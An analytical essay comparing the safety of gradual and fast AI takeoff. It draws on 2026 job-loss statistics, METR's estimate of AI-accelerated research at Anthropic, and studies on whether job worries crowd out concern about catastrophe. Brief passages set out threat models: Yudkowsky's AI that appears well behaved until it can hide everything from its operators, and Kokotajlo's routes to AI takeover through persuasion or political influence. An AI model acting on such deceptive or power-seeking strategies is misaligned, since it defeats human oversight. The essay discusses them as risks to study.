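It is easy to confuse the weak claim that a gradual takeoff is less safe than continuity arguments suggest with the strong claim that it is less safe than a fast takeoff. An example with invented figures shows how much the two claims differ.

| Illustrative case | Warning period | Response time | Result | Share of the response completed in time |
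|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.5 years | 2 years | Fails | 25% |
| Gradual takeoff, calm | 4 years | 2 years | Succeeds with 2 years to spare | 100% |
| Gradual takeoff, turbulent | 4 years | 6 years | Fails | 67% |

The weak claim holds in this illustration, because turbulence turns a comfortable success into a failure. The strong claim looks doubtful. The response fails in both the fast takeoff and the turbulent gradual one, but it is two-thirds complete in the turbulent one and only a quarter complete in the fast one.

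The response is 1.5 years late in the fast takeoff and 2 years late in the turbulent case, so the turbulent case looks worse by this measure. But institutions would have to work four times as fast to succeed in the fast takeoff, and only one and a half times as fast in the turbulent case. Estimates of response time could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If they were too high by that much, the turbulent society might need only three years and succeed, while the calm society facing a fast takeoff would need at least one year and still fail.

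These warning periods determine how far turbulence must slow the response for each claim to hold. Let *k* be the factor by which turbulence multiplies the two-year response time in calm conditions.

- If *k* is above 1, the weak claim holds, because the extra time is worth less than it would be in calm conditions.
- If *k* is above 2, the response takes more than four years and comes too late.
- If *k* is above 8, the response takes more than 16 years, and the gradual takeoff does worse than the fast one even by the share completed.

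If *k* is below 1, turbulence makes institutions respond faster, as when a crisis opens a policy window. In that case, even the weak claim is wrong about response time.

Turbulence seems unlikely to delay a response eightfold, so a better defense of the strong claim is that turbulence can destroy an institution's ability to respond at all. If a government collapsed, or the two countries that had to agree went to war, there might be no response.

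Preparations might also last longer in a calm world. If an existing law cut the response time in such a world to four months, institutions could act in time even in a fast takeoff. But after years of turbulence, the same law might be repealed or unenforceable.

Disruption could also cause a catastrophe directly, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a gradual one has a 60% chance if disruption does not cause a catastrophe first. The gradual takeoff is then more dangerous only if disruption has more than a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the 60% were 85%, that threshold would fall to one in three. The strong claim is therefore more plausible if the extra years of a gradual takeoff do little to improve the response.

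However, faster change is probably harder to absorb. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change. They cite some economists' argument that this happened in the "China shock", when many American manufacturing workers lost their jobs because of a rapid rise in imports from China. They also expect rapid progress to leave regulators and legal systems further behind and to allow less time to put safeguards in place. It might also give political elites a temporary surge of power that they could use to capture institutions.

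Slower change could greatly reduce the cost of adjustment. Suppose the yearly cost is proportional to the square of the speed of change. Spreading the same total change over four years instead of six months cuts the speed to an eighth and the yearly cost to a sixty-fourth. The cost lasts eight times as long, so the total falls to an eighth.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that the timing of this disruption matters more than the total amount. In a gradual takeoff, much of it happens while institutions are still trying to respond, whereas in a fast takeoff most of it comes with or after the dangerous systems, too late to interfere with an earlier response. This is a fair point about the response, but a fast takeoff avoids early disruption only by leaving very little time to respond.

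The worst combination may be a takeoff that begins gradually and ends fast. If turbulence had already raised the response time to six years, and the clear warning came only six months before the end, institutions would complete about 8% of the response.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate in September 2026 was about 9%, and rising. If the figure passed 15%, progress could speed up sharply after years of gradual disruption. The strong claim is most plausible in this case, because the gradual phase would have weakened institutions and the fast phase would leave them little time to respond.

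None of these works defends the strong claim. Bostrom and colleagues' case for reducing turbulence supports the weak claim, and they also aim for speedy progress. Cotton-Barratt's later warning about nuclear war during takeoff also supports only the weak claim, because he still thought slower change was less destabilising. Cunningham and colleagues find rapid progress more worrying than gradual progress, which counts against the strong claim.

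*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* states that it does not argue that an accelerated decade would be worse than progress at the usual pace. Kasirzadeh, Chin and Jedlička describe how disruption could do harm but do not compare takeoff speeds. Their work therefore supports the weak claim at most, unless one adds an estimate of how likely disruption is to cause a catastrophe by itself.

People who want to influence AI's development need to know which claim is true. If the strong claim were true, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to push for a gradual takeoff would be a mistake. In their Global Priorities Project essay, they were cautious about drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI because they feared this might encourage someone to build it and bring on a faster takeoff. That caution would be a mistake too. If only the weak claim is true, the advice still stands, but people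 who follow it must also keep institutions able to respond during the extra years.

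## Whether job disruption really comes before dangerous capability

Disruption can weaken the response to a warning only if it comes before the danger. Some writers doubt that it will. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change work slowly enough for societies to adapt. Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to arrive before weaker systems have changed much.

### Slow change, with or without time to adapt

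In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes could kill people.

Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the bun grows as the meat shrinks. As AI takes over some of the core tasks, people spend more time checking and supervising the results. For example, AI might read a radiology department's scans in seconds, but the department would still need someone to confirm each result, explain it to the patient and take the blame for errors.

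The view is compatible with rapid AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want to ask whether trials could be faster, and criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform.

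If they are right, society would have time to respond to many of AI's harms, because the friction that delays adoption also delays the harms. A hospital system that takes ten years to adopt an AI tool has those ten years to write rules for it. This reasoning works best for harms that come from widespread use.

Yudkowsky assumes much the same friction but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks world output tends to return to its usual trend whatever happens to technology, until something powerful enough breaks from the trend altogether. Before then, even impressive systems may have little visible effect. In 2021 he gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. The first version foreshadowed the far better second one, but neither had affected the world much by then.

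Yudkowsky also gives a reason why weaker systems might not provide an alarming incident. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would expect to get caught, so it would wait and appear well behaved. An AI that was certain of hiding everything could act and cause a catastrophe, even though it might be only slightly more capable. He noted that a disaster does not have to follow a smaller one that got a tenth of the news coverage.

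Yudkowsky's view implies that warnings will arrive in a fairly ordinary world. Both views predict little disruption to jobs in the years before advanced AI, so observing this would not show which is right. They differ on whether friction also slows the laboratories. A medical regulator can keep a model out of hospitals for a decade, but it cannot stop a company from using the same model to design the next one.

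### Losing control before output accelerates

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that world output is a poor measure of how close the danger is. He says the relevant milestone is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day a dangerous system starts work, the day it finishes training, or a period of several years over which people gradually lose influence.

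Faster growth and the point of no return each come some time after AI becomes able to cause them. Let *g* be the date when AI becomes able to accelerate the world economy and *a* the delay before it does. Let *p* be the date when AI becomes able to put the future beyond people's control and *b* the delay before that happens. Growth accelerates first only if *g* + *a* < *p* + *b*.

Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2028, but adoption takes eight years, so growth doesn't accelerate until 2036. If AI becomes able to take control in 2031 and needs one year to do it, the point of no return comes in 2032, four years before growth accelerates, even though the economic ability came first.

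Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might need less ability or less time to have a dangerous effect than to accelerate the whole economy. Accelerating the economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than people in a great many jobs, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day could guide a political faction. New products also need factories and testing, while political and military takeovers can be quicker. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI whose makers wrongly trusted it might only have to persuade powerful people that the safety method had worked, and many respected people would already be telling them so.

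Weaker AI could also bring about the point of no return without taking control of anything. Kokotajlo suggests that AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that AI safety problems would become much harder to solve. If rival powers kept their best AI research secret, growth would stay low because nobody could buy the results.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas directly and dominated the world's oceans. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world economic growth didn't pick up markedly until around 1850. Much of the world had therefore lost control of its future about 150 years before growth accelerated. Kokotajlo cautions against relying heavily on such analogies, and this one may not apply well to a technology that spreads by software update rather than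 by ship.

The example supports Yudkowsky's expectation that danger can arrive before growth does, but political upheaval can also arrive before growth, as it did in the Americas between 1500 and 1700. A world with ordinary growth figures could still be in turmoil because of espionage, propaganda or a military race. Kokotajlo would therefore judge takeoff by its conditions, including how many warnings there are, how worried people are and how strange the world has become. He thinks these conditions are probably only loosely connected to Christiano's output test.

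According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then deploy a system widely in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. In the notation above, Christiano thinks *a* is small, which Kokotajlo doubts.

Output can also understate disruption. The steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, and economists have argued that such technologies may at first reduce output and employment. AI could therefore disrupt a lot of work while growth looks flat or weak, so it makes sense to look at jobs directly.

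### Counting the jobs lost to AI

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

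Meanwhile, total announced job cuts through November fell 41% from a year earlier, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because AI-related cuts grew and partly because other cuts halved. Government employers, which had made very large cuts in 2025, accounted for about half of the drop in non-AI cuts.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and about 21,000 in November. The ability of AI models did not fall and recover in the same way. A few large companies can affect the count more than any change in technology, depending on when they announce their plans and how they explain them.

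Some of the cuts are still years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. Blumenfeld lists that plan among November's announcements from consumer products companies, which cut more jobs than any other industry that month.

Employers may also give the wrong reason for layoffs. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, told Cameron, in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, that AI often looks like a convenient excuse for cuts that chief executives wanted anyway. Other employers may prefer not to mention AI. New York began asking companies in 2025 to disclose whether AI had played a part in mass layoffs, and in the following year no notice cited it. According to Giella, this could mean either that AI is not causing the layoffs or that employers are not reporting it.

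Companies can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI does none of the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. A company that cuts 500 staff to pay for computing power can truthfully attribute the cuts to AI, but they are not evidence that AI can do the work of those 500 people.

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That count excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. To capture such losses, the bank also modelled AI's net effect, and in June it estimated about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries.

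These numbers are small for the United States, where employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of the roughly 160 million on their payrolls. Challenger's AI-related cuts average about 13,000 a month, or less than 1% of all layoffs. Goldman's 11,000 a month would add up to less than 0.1% of jobs in a year.

So far, AI's largest measurable effect on American hiring may be positive. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have risen 319,000 above the industry's normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they do little to help workers in other fields, such as a graphic designer who has lost her clients.

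Goldman's economists conclude that no layoff wave has arrived. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks in the autumn, the lowest level since records began. The latest figures are weaker but hardly indicate a labour shock. *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs that month, but unemployment still fell to 4%.

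### Where disruption has begun

A national average can hide seriously weak employment in a few occupations. Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that use AI more also tend to have slower payroll growth and higher unemployment. The relationship is statistically significant, but the industries that adopt AI fastest may differ in other ways, such as having overhired a few years earlier.

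Young workers seem to have been affected most. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. The study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Many of the missing 190 may never have been hired, so they would not appear in layoff counts. That would fit the wider pattern of 2026, when employers fired few people but also hired few. But the 19% is only as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened without AI. High interest rates or a slump in technology hiring could hurt many of the same young people. Also, an "exposed" occupation is one in which AI could do much of the work, whether or not employers use it.

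Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer.

The damage may be spreading. In its August research, Goldman described it as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, the bank wrote in a memo that the damage had become increasingly visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

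AI adoption could still grow a lot. The US Census Bureau's survey finds that 25% of business establishments use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The survey counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that has automated a department, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work has changed. The Bureau also widened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, which makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones. Still, adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

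Goldman expects the larger job losses to come later, and perhaps all at once. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover, rather than declining smoothly as computers improved. Companies seem to postpone painful changes while business is good.

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, or about 14 million people. At Goldman's net figure of 11,000 a month, that would take more than a century. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them shows how much of the forecast disruption has yet to happen. If it comes mostly in recessions, the timing of a labour shock will depend on the business cycle as much as on AI.

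### Faster progress inside Anthropic

AI progress appears to have sped up in at least one laboratory. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

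Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the measurement, which uses an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

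METR also tried to work out the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not explain it. The team tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

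Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Kapoor and colleagues would question how far the result extends. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with easily checked answers, so both findings can be true.

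The outcome then depends on how much of the work of building stronger AI can be turned into tasks with clear answers. Engineers can check whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher, and thousands of such improvements may add up to a dangerous system even if AI never writes a good research paper. If progress instead needs new ideas that only experts can judge, human researchers will remain a bottleneck and the acceleration should fade.

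### Is capability outrunning disruption?

On the evidence so far, capability inside at least one leading laboratory is advancing faster than AI is disrupting work outside it. The two cannot be compared directly, because METR measured a rate of progress and the labour figures measure jobs. But a faster rate of progress still affects whether job disruption or dangerous capability comes first.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that dangerous systems are six years away at the old pace of progress, and that companies need five years to adopt AI widely enough to cause a labour shock. The labour shock would then come a year before the danger. The table shows the timing if laboratories progress at each of four speeds from METR's analysis while adoption still takes five years.

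| Speed of progress in laboratories | Dangerous systems arrive after | Labour shock comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace | 5.5 years | about 6 months before |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 years | about 8 months after |
| 2 times | 3 years | 2 years after |
| 2.9 times | 2.1 years | about 3 years after |

The order reverses at 1.2 times the old pace. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest acceleration can put dangerous capability before job disruption if adoption doesn't speed up too. Adoption might speed up, because more capable AI needs less help from the people installing it. A model that can read a company's documents and learn its procedures could spread much faster than earlier business software.

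Forecasts also suggest that the order is in doubt. Goldman expects the present mix of little hiring and few layoffs to last another year before AI displaces workers in larger numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Taken literally, the two forecasts put superintelligence before the labour shock. But the extrapolation is naive, as Cotra says, because it assumes that nothing slows the acceleration, and Goldman's economists were forecasting an economy without superintelligence.

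AI researchers have long expected a gap of this kind. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The answers date from 2023, and small changes in wording can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years, so the dates are not very reliable. But a 69-year gap is far too large for wording alone to explain.

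If companies had postponed several years' worth of job cuts, a recession in 2027 might bring them all within a few months, possibly just as laboratories were reporting alarming results. AI could itself cause the recession. Goldman's tracker puts American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of the country's output. If investors lost confidence and that spending collapsed, many people would lose their jobs, which would make governments busier. Laboratories would also have less money for computing power, which would slow progress towards dangerous capability.

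A warning issued now would reach a country with 4% unemployment, and arguably one has already been issued. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. With unemployment at 4%, mass job loss cannot explain any failure to act on that finding.

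Governments should therefore not treat job losses as the signal that dangerous AI is near. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each policy to the evidence most relevant to it. Help for workers can follow changes in the labour market, but safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do. One of their suggested triggers for rethinking is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, which could happen while unemployment hardly changes.

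### Fear can arrive before the losses

Turbulence can begin before people lose their jobs. Cameron cites a survey by the pension manager TIAA in which 40% of respondents, and 51% of the youngest adults, called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. Employers' AI-related cuts in 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs. Worrying about future losses can be reasonable, but the worry is already far more widespread than the losses.

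A forecast of job losses can reach every worker on the same day, well before the losses themselves spread from one employer to the next. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The prediction runs to 2030, so it could still come true. It has already had political effects. Senator Josh Hawley cited the same unemployment range while promoting a bill on reporting AI layoffs. This fits Jedlička's argument that expectations alone can bring disruption forward.

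Fear of job loss only partly substitutes for actual job loss, though. A worried employee still pays taxes and does not need unemployment benefit, so fear alone does much less damage to public finances and to the daily work of government. Fear may also fade more easily. If the predicted unemployment does not appear, people may trust the executives who predicted it less when they warn about catastrophe, even though the forecast about jobs could be wrong and the one about dangerous systems right.

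Fear of job losses can also delay them. In an analysis that Cameron describes, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek contrast a runaway scenario of widespread job displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism limit adoption and keep the effects on work manageable. Workers would be better off in the second scenario, but the labour market would be an even poorer guide to how capable the laboratories' models had become.

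## Whether immediate harms crowd out concern about catastrophe

Far more people already fear losing work to AI than have lost it. If people can worry only so much, this fear could leave them with less concern about catastrophe when a later warning comes. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and researchers have since tested it mostly on climate change.

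### Limited worry and limited attention

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, distinguish the hypothesis that worry is finite from the claim that attention is finite, which is easily confused with it. If worry is finite, becoming more worried about one threat makes people less worried about others. Finite attention means that people think and talk less about the other threats, though they may fear them as much as before. For example, a father whose child is in hospital may read nothing about the climate for a month, yet rate the problem as seriously as ever when a pollster asks.

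One concern can crowd out another by reducing either the worry or the attention people give it, and these would affect the response to a warning about AI differently. If a labour shock made people worry less about catastrophe, they might oppose costly measures against it. If it only drew their attention away, they would still support those measures when asked, but few would write to their representatives or change their vote over them.

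A legislature is also limited more by attention than by how much its members can worry. A committee with time for 40 hearings a year cannot hold 60, even if its members become more worried.

### Climate concern in a recession and a pandemic

Early evidence seemed to support the hypothesis. After the 2008 recession, Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh each reported that economic worries had displaced concern about climate change. They saw this as increased doubt that the problem was real or severe. But national opinion can shift during a recession for reasons unrelated to people's finances.

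Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and again in 2011. If money worries push out climate worries, the people whose finances or local economies suffered most should have changed their minds most. The researchers found little evidence of this, either for belief in climate change or for the priority people gave to climate policy. Belief fell mainly in line with political cues, the signals people get from politicians about what to think. Leiserowitz later predicted, in E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, that climate attitudes would probably hold steady in the next downturn even as voters focused on the economy.

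The COVID-19 pandemic tested that prediction. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. The fourth measure, its seriousness "for you and your family", fell by an average of only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

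Attention to climate change fell much more. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. About 24 times as many mentioned "covid".

Sisco and colleagues found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Their early results, in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about the climate. Weber, who originated the hypothesis, co-wrote the study, which provides some of the best evidence against it.

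Some evidence still points the other way. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and elections. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But tweets show only what people choose to post. If anxious users switched to posting about the virus while climate professionals carried on as usual, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer without anyone becoming less afraid. Surveys that follow the same people over time avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight.

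Concern about AI catastrophe might be less durable than concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, which it may not have been in 2008. People tend to hold steadier views on subjects they have known about for longer, and most have known about the idea of AI catastrophe for only a few years.

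However, a virus and a warming climate are separate threats, whereas AI would cause both the job losses and the catastrophe. In the pandemic data, attention to unemployment rose together with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was causing the unemployment. News of AI layoffs could likewise draw attention to AI as a whole, including its worst dangers.

### An experiment in the opposite direction

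The best-known experiments on AI and crowding out test the reverse concern, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. Two of the experiments had only American participants, and the third was half American and half British.

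Participants read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, these covered existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily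 have been chance.

These results count against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, but they don't show whether job losses would crowd out concern about catastrophe. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The greater concern about immediate harms might therefore displace concern about existential ones, even if the reverse doesn't happen.

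Hoes and Gilardi collected data that bear on the reverse effect. One group in their experiments read only about immediate harms, and the experiments also measured views on existential risk. The text of their article gives no estimate of this effect, but the data are public, so another researcher could calculate one.

Even that would not fully answer how people respond to a warning during a labour shock. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read either ordinary news or reports of mass layoffs, and then show half of each group a credible warning, such as a failed safety test. The table gives invented figures for the share of participants who support halting a dangerous training run.

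| News read first | Support without a warning | Support with a warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Mass layoffs, if they crowd out the warning | 50% | 53% | +3 points |
| Mass layoffs, if they reinforce the warning | 50% | 66% | +16 points |

The seven-point gap between the first two effects would be the evidence for crowding out. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than the 6,400 or so participants needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of that size.

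The experiment should also make participants choose between concerns. Someone can rate every danger on a list as extremely important, so ratings alone are not enough to show a limit on attention. Participants could divide ten hours of parliamentary time between unemployment and AI safety, or pick which of several articles to read next.

Reading about layoffs is also much milder than being laid off. Researchers could study something closer to a real labour shock by questioning the same workers before and after their employer cut jobs, much as Mildenberger and Leiserowitz did for the recession. Effects on institutions would need a separate study. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against simple distraction in individuals, but the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention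 remain an open question.

### What fear of automation makes people want

Worry affects policy only if it changes what people ask for. In three experiments in 2019, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, told Americans about the threat automation posed to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that learning about automation neither increased support for policies that would prepare workers for it nor reduced opposition to globalisation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the larger threat to jobs.

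Colombe Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* describes a later American experiment with a similar result. Reading a story about automation did not increase people's support for government intervention.

News about automation seems to have had little effect on what people wanted from government, at least before AI layoffs became a regular news story. This weakens both the hope that job fears will make the public demand action on AI and the worry that they will fill the political agenda with demands for help. However, the experiments only gave people brief information about a fairly distant threat, and someone who has seen half their department laid off may react quite differently.

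In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that workers mostly saw new workplace technology as a good thing and had little desire to slow it down. The minority who were worried did want to slow it down, but they didn't support compensating the people it harmed any more than other workers did. If that pattern holds for AI, then as more workers become worried, demand for slower progress would grow more than demand for unemployment benefits, and safety advocates could use that support for slowing down.

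People's views can also change without fear. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had British adults use generative AI in an experiment with 1,041 participants. Using it made people more positive about the technology and no more afraid for their jobs, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. A demand for a larger safety net is therefore not always a sign of alarm about AI.

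### Worried about both

In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans were concerned about jobs and about losing control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the most useful of these polls, a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that asked about both. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half put that much importance on promoting innovation, and slightly fewer on competing with China. Most adults (64%) thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

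Other surveys found similar levels of concern about catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. In another poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

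Concern about catastrophe also seems to have grown among liberals, but not conservatives, while AI layoffs were becoming a political issue. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

If people had a finite pool of worry, we would expect a fall in both groups as fear for jobs spread. The split looks more like the recession study's result, in which people followed political leaders. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and conservatives may be following him. If so, a party leader who dismissed a warning could weaken the response to it more than a rise in unemployment would.

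Individual warnings were also still changing minds in 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard talk on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public.

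None of these polls rules out the possibility that immediate harms draw attention away from catastrophic risks. They asked people to rate each concern separately, so the ratings do not show which one would decide a vote or prompt a phone call. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who took part in the Associated Press survey, said his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate near his home. He may well also want AI to stay under human control, but he would probably talk to a candidate about the trucks.

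Job loss may itself be one of the serious risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over five years. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if organisations and governments took no further precautions. Even with practical precautions, they thought both dangerous capabilities and "inequality & unemployment" had more than a 10% chance of causing one.

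The study's definition of a catastrophe includes a financial loss of $100 billion, about 0.3% of American annual output, so a severe labour shock could easily qualify without threatening anyone's survival. Still, these experts would not consider time spent addressing unemployment wasted.

### Where political effort went in 2026

In Congress, much of the visible effort on AI's immediate harms went into helping workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a series of bills, many of which would offer training to people whose jobs disappear. Senator Hawley's bill would require employers to report layoffs caused by AI. If employers answered more candidly than they have in New York, these reports would give lawmakers better evidence about a labour shock, but no information about what AI systems can do.

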